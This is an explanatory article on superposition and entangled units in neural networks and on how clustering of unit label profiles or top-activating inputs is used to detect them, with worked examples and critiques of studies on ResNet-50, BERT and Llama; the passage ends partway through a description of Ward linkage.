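# Superposition in single neural network units and its detection by clustering

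## Units, concepts and superposition

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as the name of the animal in the photograph. Each layer consists of units that each hold one number, and those between the input and the output are called hidden units. One way to begin studying how the network reaches its output is to find out what makes a given hidden unit respond. In image classifiers, some units respond to one kind of thing, such as curves or the heads of dogs. Other units respond to several things that have nothing obvious in common.

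The best-known explanation of these mixed units is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its inputs than the layer has units, so properties have to share units. Clustering, which sorts data into groups of similar items, is one way to find mixed units among the thousands in a layer. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, applied it to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Some of their groups contained units that affected several parts of a dog at once, and they read these groups as "suggesting superposition of several labels". How well a cluster supports this reading depends first on what "superposition" and "label" mean.

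### Units, features and directions

A hidden unit computes a number for each input, called its activation, in two steps. It first multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights learned in training and adds up the results, plus a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum, most commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Most of the literature calls a unit a neuron. In a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position of an image, the natural unit is a channel, meaning one set of weights and its responses across the image.

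A layer of d units produces d activations for every input. These can be treated as the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. Wehrheim and colleagues studied the last layer before ResNet-50's output, which has 2,048 units, so each photograph becomes a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

A concept is a property of the input that a person could name, such as "ear" or "French text". Experiments use a measurable label as a stand-in for the concept, such as the region of an image that a segmentation program marks as ear. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not anybody has a name for it. This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing to any of them.

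A concept can be read from a layer's activations without being one of the layer's features. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a hypothetical layer with one unit for red circles, another for red squares, another for blue circles, and so on for every pair of colour and shape. A simple classifier trained on these activations could identify red objects without error by adding up all the "red" units. Yet it would be odd to say the layer has a feature for red, since it represents the pairs.

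The usual working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on for a given input, then the layer's activations are approximately

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is a list of d numbers, one per unit. A feature that is present pushes the point h along its own direction, and the stronger the feature, the further the push. When w points along a single axis, the feature has a unit to itself. Otherwise it spreads over several units. The assumption has a good deal of support, beginning with the old finding that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". It also has known exceptions, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

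### Why a feature might line up with a unit

In the sum above, the axes are no different from any other directions. If the layer is linear, with no ReLU, we can rotate all the feature directions together and apply the opposite rotation to the next layer's weights. Every unit's activation may change, but the network's output stays the same. In such a layer there is no reason to expect a feature to sit on one unit rather than across many, or to expect a single unit to have a particular meaning.

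A non-linearity that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry. Suppose a layer has two units and represents two features whose strengths are never negative. If each feature has its own axis, a ReLU on the units leaves every combination of the features unchanged. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, the first points along (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (0.71, −0.71). When only the second feature is active, at full strength, the ReLU changes −0.71 to zero and gives the point (0.71, 0). The two features produce the same point when both are active at half strength, so the next layer cannot distinguish the two cases. Features on the axes don't lose information in this way, which favors placing them there during training. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis.

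Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass ten artificial features through five hidden ReLU units. For each setting, they trained a thousand networks and kept the best. Many units represented a single feature, but as the features became rarer in the data, more units represented several. Both kinds of unit could occur in the same network. They point out that the experiment has a weakness, because the network gains nothing from the ReLU on its hidden layer. If that layer has a bias, training shifts the units into the positive range, where the ReLU has no effect.

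### Entangled and polysemantic units

A unit is entangled if its measurements show several concepts and disentangled if they show only one. Wehrheim and colleagues use both terms for the representations they found in ResNet-50. The terms describe a result without specifying its cause.

The literature usually calls a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that intervening on a polysemantic unit's activation must also alter the behaviour associated with each concept. The definition also depends on which concepts count as unrelated. Neuroscientists found a neuron in the human brain that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. As Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) recall in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, it also responded to pictures of Lisa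 Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. With the two actresses as labels, these responses show that the neuron is entangled, but whether it is polysemantic depends on whether we judge the actresses to be unrelated concepts or parts of a single concept, the television programme.

### Superposition

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature must overlap with some of the others. Reading out one feature then also picks up a little of those it overlaps with, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Superposition can still be useful because most features are absent from most inputs. Few photographs contain a dog's snout, for example, and fewer contain both a snout and a church window. Features that are rarely active together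 rarely interfere, and a non-linear function can filter out much of the remaining interference.

The idea of superposition is older than this use of the word. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces it to early studies of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, and to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the embedding of "tie" is roughly a sum of several vectors, and the most important ones lie close to words for clothing and for competition records.

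What Elhage and colleagues added was a network in which the question has a definite answer, because they made the features themselves. Each input to their toy model is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network compresses the list into m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

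h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and the model uses the same directions to read the features out. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with a larger penalty for errors on more important features. The hidden units are linear, and the model applies a ReLU only at the output.

Without the output ReLU, the network kept the m most important features, stored them at right angles and dropped the rest, however rare the features were. With the ReLU it did the same as long as features were common. As they became rarer it began to store more features than it had hidden units. Five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, settled into a regular pentagon in two dimensions. (Features that tend to occur together arrange themselves differently.)

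*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two features and one unit to show why rarity matters so much. Each feature is present independently with probability p. The unit takes the value +1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, and the readout assigns positive values to the first and negative values to the second. The readout is exact unless both features are present, when they cancel and it misses both, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always reading the second as absent gives an error of p. Sharing the unit therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.05 it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. This advantage depends on the non-linear readout, because the best linear one leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

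### Three features in two units

The smallest case in which the whole pattern is visible has three features and two linear hidden units. The three directions have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use these three vectors to store the colours red, green and blue in a plane, and trained toy models arrive at the same triangle without help. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, the two activations are

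first unit = f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2, second unit = (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃)

To read out a feature, one multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adds the products. The result is 1 when the activations equal that direction and −1/2 when they equal either of the other two directions.

When the first feature is active at strength 1 and the other two are absent, the activations are (1, 0). The readout for the first feature is 1, and the readouts for the second and third are both −1/2, which is interference. A ReLU at the output turns the two negative numbers into zeros, so the result is (1, 0, 0), which matches the input. By symmetry, the same holds for each of the other features alone, at any strength.

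When the second and third features are both active at strength 1, their vertical parts cancel and the activations are (−1, 0). The readout for the first feature is −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. The readouts for the second and third are each 1 from the feature itself plus −1/2 from the other, so both features are read at 1/2, half their true strength.

| Active features | First unit | Second unit | Readouts before the ReLU | Readouts after it |
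|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second only | −1/2 | √3/2 | −1/2, 1, −1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Third only | −1/2 | −√3/2 | −1/2, −1/2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Second and third | −1 | 0 | −1, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The halving is a fault of this particular readout, since the information is still there. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that as long as at most two of the three features are active, each point of the plane corresponds to exactly one combination of strengths, so a better readout could recover the strengths. No readout can do this when all three are active, because different combinations can then give the same point. Equal amounts of all three give (0, 0), the same as an empty input, and a dark red gives the same point as a medium salmon.

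The first unit carries all three features, since its activation rises by 1 with the first and falls by 1/2 with each of the others. The second unit carries the second and third features with opposite signs and does not respond to the first. Both units are entangled, but a researcher who collected only the inputs that activate the first unit most would find the first feature every time and call the unit disentangled. Switching on each feature in turn and recording both increases and decreases in activation would reveal all three.

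The angles between the directions also don't determine which features each unit carries. Rotating all three directions by 15 degrees makes both units carry all three features but leaves every number in the last two columns of the table unchanged.

### What is observed and what explains it

Superposition is a claim about a layer, and it is one explanation for the entanglement observed in a unit. Interpreting a mixed cluster depends on distinguishing the two.

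Superposition implies entanglement, because if a layer represents more features than it has units, and every feature affects at least one unit, then some unit must carry two or more features. But entanglement can occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the simplest counterexample, in which two features at right angles in a two-unit layer are rotated by 45 degrees. Each unit then responds to both features, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features and the features are still at right angles. Measurement noise and labels that occur together in the data can also make a unit look mixed. In the three-feature example, the evidence for superposition is that the layer has only two units and a readout can recover all three features. The activations of one unit don't show how many features and units the layer has, or whether a readout can recover the features.

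The word "superposition" is also used in different senses. Wehrheim and colleagues introduce feature superposition as a common name for representations that spread over many units, which is broader than the sense Elhage and colleagues gave it. Olah had already distinguished superposition from composition, in which a representation can also spread over several units. For example, a layer with one unit for green and one for square represents a green square by activating both units, but each unit is perfectly disentangled and there are no more features than units.

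Specialists also disagree about how well established superposition is in large networks. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, write that there is ample evidence that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Barez and colleagues hold that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that the existence of polysemantic neurons does not by itself show that superposition causes them. The rotated pair of features is enough to prove the second point.

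### Clustering

A clustering method uses a measure of distance to sort points into groups whose members are closer to one another than to other points. The three methods relevant here differ mainly in what the researcher must choose beforehand.

In k-means, the user chooses the number of clusters, k. The method starts from k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This tends to make the squared distances within clusters small, although it can stop at a solution that is not the best. The method always returns k clusters, even when the data have no groups.

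Hierarchical clustering, in its usual form, starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one is left, which yields a tree of merges. The researcher cuts the tree at a chosen distance, so clusters further apart than this threshold stay separate. Raising the threshold gives fewer, larger clusters. The researcher must also choose a linkage rule, which defines the distance between two clusters, for example as the average distance over all pairs of points, one from each cluster, or the distance between the two furthest points.

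Density-based methods group points that lie in crowded regions separated by emptier space. With HDBSCAN, the most relevant of these methods here, the user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance. Its main settings in scikit-learn, a standard Python machine learning library, are the minimum cluster size and the number of neighbours a point needs to count as part of a dense region. HDBSCAN can find clusters of uneven size and irregular shape, and it leaves isolated points unassigned.

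A common check on the result is the silhouette score. For a point i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster. Let b(i) be its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

A point whose average distance is 1 to the other points in its own cluster and 4 to those in the nearest other cluster has a score of 3/4. Scores range from −1 to 1. A score near zero means that the point lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative score means that it would fit better in the neighbouring one. A point that forms a cluster alone gets zero by convention. The average over all points measures the quality of the whole clustering. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.7 is strong, above 0.5 reasonable and above 0.25 weak. High values are harder to reach in spaces of many dimensions, where distances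 tend to become alike. Because b(i) is undefined when there is only one cluster, the score can be used to compare two clusters with three, but not to test whether there should be only one.

Researchers have applied these methods to mixed units in two ways, which differ in what counts as a point. In the design of Wehrheim and colleagues, each point is a unit. Its coordinates form a label profile, a list of numbers giving how strongly the unit is tied to each label, and clustering groups units that affect the same labels. In the other design, each point is an input, or part of an input, that strongly excites a single chosen unit. Several well-separated clusters of these inputs are a sign that the unit is entangled. When the points are units, the sign of entanglement is a cluster whose members each have several large entries in their label profiles. The number of clusters is not a sign in this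 case, because a layer of perfectly disentangled units would also fall into many clusters, one for each concept.

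## Grouping units by the labels they affect

There is no direct way to turn the activations of a classifier's units back into an image, so Wehrheim and colleagues built a method for doing this. They wanted to see which parts of a dog correspond to each of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last hidden layer. They used StyleGAN-XL, an image generator that can produce pictures of every class in ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs ResNet-50 was trained on. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a style code, into an image, and a small change to the code alters the image smoothly.

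### From a unit to a label profile

The first step links the classifier to the generator. Wehrheim and colleagues generated 5,000 images for each of several classes, all of which ResNet-50 classified correctly, and recorded the activations r that each image produced. Since they knew the style code w behind every image, they could fit a linear regression that predicts the code from the activations:

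w̃ = Ar + b

The matrix A has one column of coefficients for each unit, and b is a constant. When Wehrheim and colleagues fed the predicted code to the generator, the new image closely resembled the original. They also tried two small non-linear networks in place of the regression, and these did about equally well for ResNet-50.

Next, they took the activations for one image and varied a single unit in steps from its lowest to its highest value in the data, keeping the other 2,047 units fixed and generating an image at each step. The style code depends linearly on the activations, so raising unit j by δ adds δ times the jth column of A to the style code, whatever the starting image. Across the generated images, a dog's ears might grow longer while the rest of the picture stays much the same.

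To measure these changes for thousands of units, they trained a segmentation program to mark nine parts of a dog: nose, snout, eyes, ears, tongue, head, body, legs and tail. The program uses the generator's internal activations and needed only five hand-labelled images per class. For each part they computed the area, the luminance (brightness), the entropy (how varied or smooth the surface is), and the eccentricity and angle of an ellipse fitted to the part. This gives 45 numbers per image, and a unit's label profile is the median change in each number over 100 example images. They mostly used one measure at a time, so a profile for area has nine entries.

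On another five hand-labelled images per class, the segmentation tended to do better on large and common parts than on small or rare ones. Most of the errors were along the borders of the parts. An error that stays the same throughout a sequence of images does not affect measurements of change.

A more basic limit is that the pipeline reverses the direction of influence. In the classifier, ears in the image influence the unit, but the regression predicts ear size from the units. ResNet-50 does not generate images, so a unit that "affects" ears is only one whose higher activation goes with larger ears when the other units stay fixed. Regression coefficients are also hard to estimate for units that rise and fall together, because many combinations of coefficients fit the data almost equally well.

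### Label sparsity

Wehrheim and colleagues summarised each profile by a score called label sparsity, which they took from earlier work on matrix factorisation:

s = (√k − L1/L2) / (√k − 1)

Here k is the number of entries in the profile, L1 is the sum of their absolute values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. If m labels change by the same amount a and the others do not change, then L1 = ma and L2 = a√m, so L1/L2 = √m. With the nine areas, √k = 3 and the score is (3 − √m)/2.

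| Labels that change equally | L1/L2 | Label sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 1.41 | 0.79 |
| Three | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| All nine | 3 | 0 |

The score depends only on the proportions within the profile. A unit that changes only the size of the ears scores 1, whether it doubles them, enlarges them by a thousandth or shrinks them. A sparse unit may therefore have very little effect on the image.

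Different profiles can also share a score. Suppose a unit changes one label by 1 and the other eight by 0.1 each. Then L1 is 1.8 and L2 is √1.08, so the ratio is √3, the same as for a unit that changes three labels equally. Small measurement errors on the other labels can therefore make a disentangled unit look mixed.

The score also depends on the length of the list. A unit that changes all nine areas equally scores 0 when the list contains only those areas. On the full list of 45 measures, it scores 0.65 if the other 36 stay the same, because most of the entries are then zero. Scores are therefore comparable only between profiles that use the same list of measures.

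### The clusters in ResNet-50

Wehrheim and colleagues focused on dogs, whose breeds share parts but differ in details such as fur colour and ear shape. For each breed, the distribution of label sparsity had a long tail, with a few units much sparser than the rest. The sparsest units changed leg length, eye size or ear length.

They then used t-SNE, which places points in a plane so that similar ones tend to remain neighbours, to map all 2,048 units by their area profiles. They coloured each unit by the label it changed most. The units for snout, ear and head overlapped, while those for legs and body had their own regions. t-SNE is good for spotting such patterns but distorts the distances between groups, so the overlap only roughly indicates how similar the profiles are.

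Wehrheim and colleagues compared the profiles more directly by hierarchical clustering, and they display three of the resulting clusters. Units in cluster 9 change a single concept, while units in clusters 18 and 65 change combinations of the labels that had overlapped on the map. Wehrheim and colleagues interpret these two clusters as a sign of superposition. The numbering implies at least 65 clusters, averaging at most about 32 units each, but the text does not give the linkage rule, the distance at which they cut the tree, or the number of clusters of each kind. The three examples show that both kinds of cluster occurred, but not how common either was.

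Wehrheim and colleagues use "superposition" loosely. In the strict sense, the layer would have to represent more features than its 2,048 dimensions. Nine labels, or even 45 measures, fit easily into that many dimensions, so the fact that some units change three of them together does not show that the layer lacks room. The layer may well represent thousands of other features, but the profiles contain no information about them. The three may also change together simply because the snout and ears are parts of the head and change size with it.

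It is unknown whether the clusters would survive a statistical check. One check would be to compare them with a null distribution, made by clustering artificial profiles that have no groups in the same way and counting how often equally distinct clusters appear. Another would be to repeat the analysis with different images and see whether the same units end up together. Wehrheim and colleagues report neither check in the main text or the supplement, and they kept the same wording about superposition in the version published at ECCV 2024, a computer vision conference. No later study seems to have repeated or tested the clustering.

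The supplement contains related evidence on how widely each label is spread over the units. For every measure, the changes across all units followed a roughly normal distribution, with no separate group of units that had especially strong effects. Wehrheim and colleagues concluded that several units may represent a feature together, and that the layer may not be disentangled into single units that each strongly encode one feature. They also applied the sparsity formula to each label's 2,048 changes, one per unit. The tongue was sparse, meaning that relatively few units accounted for most of its change, while the head was spread over many.

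This second kind of sparsity differs from label sparsity. In a table with a row for each unit and a column for each label, label sparsity measures a row, while the scores for tongue and head measure columns. If 500 units each changed only the head, the head would be widely distributed, yet all 500 units would be disentangled. So the supplement's result does not contradict the existence of cluster 9, nor does it support the superposition reading of clusters 18 and 65.

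A unit's profile can also differ between classes of images. In a test with four kinds of fungi, one unit changed the size of the cap in three of them, but in the stinkhorn it mainly changed the cap's colour. The unit might look disentangled if it were measured on only one of these classes, but it has at least two effects across all four.

### Describing a unit by its inputs or its outputs

A clustering method uses only the descriptions of the units. Two units with identical profiles have a distance of zero, so the method will group them together however much they differ in other ways. The choice of description therefore determines which clusters can appear.

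In a network that classifies handwritten digits, one unit might respond to closed loops and raise the score for "8". A second might also respond to loops but raise the score for "0", and a third might respond to crossing strokes and raise the score for "8". Grouping these units by their effect on the output puts the first with the third, whereas grouping them by what excites them puts the first with the second.

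Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, investigated how much this matters in practice. They call descriptions of the first sort upstream and the second sort downstream. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. For every pair of units in a layer, they computed four similarity measures, each with and without normalisation.

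The two upstream measures were how strongly two units' activations vary together across images and how similar the units are in their sensitivity to small changes in the pixels. The first downstream measure compared the two units' effects on the network's ten outputs. The second measured how much one unit's effect on the loss, the quantity that training reduces, depends on the other unit's activation.

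Lange and colleagues then searched for the grouping with the highest modularity. Modularity is the total similarity within groups minus the amount expected if the similarity of two units depended only on how similar each is to units in general. Maximising it also determines the number of groups, which was rarely more than six.

The upstream measures largely agreed with one another about which units belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. The researchers had expected all eight measures to give broadly consistent results. They also analysed 500 untrained networks and found much of the same agreement among the downstream measures, whereas the upstream measures agreed only after training. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the groups they find.

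Lange and colleagues also tested dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. It increased modularity more than either of the other two techniques they tried, although they had predicted that it would reduce modularity by spreading functions over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, but units within a group had become near-copies of one another. A tight cluster can therefore be a set of redundant units, and near-copies of an entangled unit would cluster as tightly as near-copies of a disentangled one.

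The label profiles from ResNet-50 are closer to the upstream kind, since they reflect which image properties go with a unit's activation. Wehrheim and colleagues separately examined the effect on the classifier's decision by feeding the altered images back into ResNet-50. Some units changed the probability of the original class by more than 0.15 on average, and most of these mattered for only one breed. Two units in the same "ear" cluster could therefore affect the classification differently.

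Units can also be grouped by requiring similarity on both the input and output sides. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ADAG* for units of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. For each text, they listed how much each input token (a word or piece of a word) contributed to a unit's activation, and how much that activation contributed to the scores of the most likely next tokens. They had often seen units with similar input contributions push the output in opposite directions.

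To keep such units apart, they computed a similarity for each list, replaced negative values with zero, and took the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over texts. The harmonic mean is low whenever either value is low. Two units with similarities of 0.9 on the input side and 0.1 on the output side have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

Arora and colleagues compared this with k-means applied to the two lists joined end to end, on questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. With 64 clusters, 10.3% of the pairs within the k-means clusters had entirely opposite effects on the output. The share was 0.0% with the combined similarity and spectral clustering, which groups points by the similarities between them. The clusters were also much more even in size. But the average silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are,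 rose only from 0.02 to 0.19, below the usual rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.25 for even a weak grouping.

Training can make upstream and downstream groups coincide more closely. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a small convolutional network for MNIST with an extra training term that pulls units with the same preferred digit towards similar activations. With this constraint, the network relied more on separate pathways for each digit, and these pathways overlapped significantly less. Here the grouping by input carried over to how the network computes its output, but the experimenters had imposed the clusters.

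### Which labels are on the list

Even on one side of the network, a unit can look entangled or disentangled depending on the labels. Suppose a unit changes the areas of the snout, ear and head equally. With the nine original labels, its sparsity is 0.63. If we merge these three labels into one, "head region", the same unit changes only one of the seven remaining labels, and its sparsity is 1. Finer labels, such as separate ones for the length and width of an ear, can lower the sparsity.

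The choice of measure matters in the same way. Wehrheim and colleagues found that ranking units by the area, eccentricity or angle of the ears picked out partly different units. The unit that most changed the entropy of the head made its colouring much smoother but had only a small effect on luminance. They also found a unit that tended to shift the whole dog towards the lower right of the picture. A pure shift doesn't change any areas, so such a unit would look inactive in an area profile.

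In *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations* (2024), Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They labeled 522 short sentences by nine linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the sentence is a question. Then, for each of the 768 units in each of BERT's 12 layers, they compared all pairs of sentences to find which differences in the labels best predict how far apart the unit's activations for the two sentences are.

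In the version of the method they used, the prediction is a weighted sum:

squared distance ≈ W₁d₁ + W₂d₂ + … + W₉d₉

Each d is 1 if the two sentences differ on that label and 0 if they agree, and the weights W cannot be negative. To measure a label's importance, Jalouzot and colleagues scrambled its values while accounting for its correlations with the other labels, then measured how much worse the prediction became. The nine importances, divided by the overall quality of the prediction, form the unit's profile. They grouped these profiles with k-means and chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score.

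Four of the five clusters in layer 5 each had one dominant label, about ten times as important as any other. These labels were question or statement, type of subject ("he" or "the boy"), animacy of the subject, and tense. The fifth cluster was a catch-all. Layers 1 to 3 each had two clusters, one for question or statement and one for type of subject, and layer 4 added one for animacy. Each layer from 6 onwards had one cluster for question or statement and one catch-all, and Jalouzot and colleagues concluded that the later layers show no disentanglement with respect to the labels they studied. The silhouette score cannot select a single cluster, so a layer whose units formed one continuous group would also have been divided in two.

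This is stronger evidence for disentangled units than a few example clusters, because it covers every unit in the layer. The catch-all clusters are harder to interpret. A unit might be in one because it encodes several of the nine properties, or because it encodes something else and the nine properties predict it poorly. Dividing by prediction quality makes the profiles comparable, but it also removes the number that would help distinguish these two cases.

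The weighted sum is also limited because it treats each label separately. Suppose a unit responds only to questions in the past tense. Changing the tense or whether the sentence is a question can change the unit's activation, so both labels receive weight and the unit looks mixed, although it responds to one specific combination. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) explains that the general form of the method allows for such combinations by using a matrix of weights, in which the diagonal entries stand for single labels and the others for interactions between labels. Jalouzot and colleagues set the interactions aside for simplicity.

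A short list of related labels will also miss unrelated concepts that share a unit. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) avoided a fixed list of parts in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. The CLIP model places images and texts in a common space, with each picture near its description. The researchers traced each unit's effect on the output through the attention heads in later layers, which pass information between regions of the image. Each unit's effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in the common space approximated it well.

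Gandelsman and colleagues then expressed each direction as a combination of a few texts. A single unit often received unrelated descriptions, such as ships and cars. They used these pairings to generate images that CLIP misclassified, by adding concepts that share units with the wrong class. This success is evidence that the mixed descriptions capture something the model uses. Labels for nine parts of a dog could not reveal such a unit, because a unit that responded to both ears and church windows would appear in a cluster for ears and count as disentangled.

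### How many groups, and how many groups per unit

The number of clusters has a similar effect to the fineness of the labels. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the units of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, into 10, 15 or 20 modules. The 10-module division had a large module for algorithmic programming, which split into more specialised ones in the 20-module division, including one for analysing and debugging code. Whether a module seems to serve one function or several therefore depends partly on how many modules the researcher chooses.

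Most clustering methods also put each unit in exactly one group, which is awkward for entangled units because they might reasonably belong to several. If many units share the same mixture of labels, they can form a mixed group like clusters 18 and 65. A unit with a rare mixture must either join a larger group, where its other labels are easily overlooked, or remain on its own.

The largest recent study of this kind, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), partly avoids the problem by clustering at several levels of detail. The researchers ran ten million texts through Llama-3.1-8B. For each text, they kept the five units in each layer that they estimated had the most influence on the model's prediction of the next token. They linked two units if both were kept for the same texts much more often than expected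 from their individual frequencies. A community detection algorithm, which looks for densely linked groups, then divided this network at six resolutions. A unit can belong to different groups at different resolutions, but to only one at each.

Shilov and colleagues formed the groups without labels and worked out afterwards what each group does. They also tested the groups on new texts by ablation, which means setting the activations of chosen units to zero. They measured the effect by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation, which is zero when the two are identical. One group of six units, spread over six layers, helps the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Ablating these six units gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random units usually had almost no effect. When they kept the six units, along with four that are important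 for a large share of all texts, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 units in those layers, the median was 0.053.

These tests compare the groups with random units and check them on data that was not used to form the groups. Both kinds of evidence are missing for the ResNet-50 clusters. So far, groups of up to 128 units have accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of the new texts, and many of the remaining predictions may depend on larger sets of units.

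The "an" group also shows a weakness of profiles that record the effect of ablating one unit at a time. Its six units are largely redundant, so removing any one of them has almost no effect, but removing several can change the prediction substantially. All six would therefore have nearly empty profiles, which would give little basis for clustering them together.

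## Grouping the inputs that excite a single unit

The label profiles in the previous section can reveal only concepts that someone listed in advance, but clustering can also be used without a list. The researcher picks one unit, runs a large collection of images or texts through the network, keeps the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, and clusters them by similarity. This shows whether the inputs form one group or, as in an entangled unit, several.

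Researchers commonly measure the similarity of these inputs by the activations of the whole layer, because the unit's own activation is high on all of them and so does not help to tell them apart. Two photographs that excite a unit equally can still differ in the activations of thousands of other units, and clustering uses those differences. The groups therefore reflect how the whole layer represents the inputs, and the differences between groups may not affect the unit's activation.

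### Multifaceted feature visualization

The design grew out of attempts to draw what a unit responds to. In activation maximisation, a program starts from a random image and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen unit. If the unit responds to several kinds of image, the result tends to mix their colours and parts. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, avoided this by sorting real images into groups, then drawing one picture per group. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) credits Wei and colleagues with an earlier attempt to reveal the different sides of a class by clustering activations over a whole training set.

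Nguyen and colleagues used CaffeNet, a close variant of the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. For an output unit such as "bell pepper", they took all of the roughly 1,300 training images of that class and recorded 4,096 activations in a late layer for each image. They reduced these activations to 50 numbers, used t-SNE to reduce those to two, and divided the resulting points into ten groups with k-means. For each group, they averaged the 15 images nearest the centre and started activation maximisation from this blurred average. The resulting pictures for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, and green peppers on the plant. Those for "grocery store" included rows of produce, a cashier, and the front of a shop. Nguyen and colleagues called these kinds of input the unit's facets.

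Hidden units have no class of their own, so for each one they collected the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that excited it most. Units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets, but the facets grew more diverse in later layers. One unit in the sixth layer produced pictures that seemed to combine a scuba diver with a turtle, and its top 15 images also included whales and sharks. They suggested it might be a "something underwater" unit. Their groups might have mixed different kinds of image, in which case using more groups would have separated the divers from the animals. Or the unit might really represent an amalgam or an abstract concept. They tried two other techniques for tracing the unit's activation back to the pixels, but neither showed which explanation was right.

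They set the number of groups to ten by hand and left open how to find the true number, so k-means would have returned ten groups for any unit. The drawing step is a partial check, because it depends on the chosen unit as well as on the layer. For one hidden unit, the program started from images as different as a white photocopier and a truck and drew a yellow dog each time, so the difference between the starting images had little to do with what excited the unit most. A group of stuffed peppers also did not produce a picture of stuffed peppers, perhaps because the stuffing has little effect on the unit. *DUNE* (2026) addresses this weakness by grouping inputs according to which units of the previous layer drove the activation.

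### From groups of images to concept vectors

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, used the groups to split a unit into several directions in activation space. They studied Inception V3, another ImageNet classifier, at a layer near its end called Mixed_7b, which has 2,048 channels. Their data were 130 random images from each ImageNet class. They averaged every channel over all positions, which turned each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, and then followed four steps for each unit:

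1. Take the 100 images on which the unit's activation is highest.
2. Measure the straight-line distance between their lists, apply hierarchical clustering, cut the tree at a distance of 15, and count the groups.
3. Run k-means with that number of groups, and remove images that are unlike the rest of their group.
4. Drop any group with fewer than five images, average the lists in each remaining group, and scale the average to length 1.

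Hierarchical clustering determines the number of groups of images. O'Mahony and colleagues tuned the distance threshold to suit the layer. The centres from k-means make outliers easy to identify. The last step produces a concept vector, a direction that points towards one group.

The linkage rule matters as well. They used Ward linkage, which always merges the two groups whose union adds least to the total squared distance between points and the mean of their group. For groups with n₁ and n₂ members whose means are a distance D apart, a merge adds

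n₁n₂D² / (n₁ + n₂)

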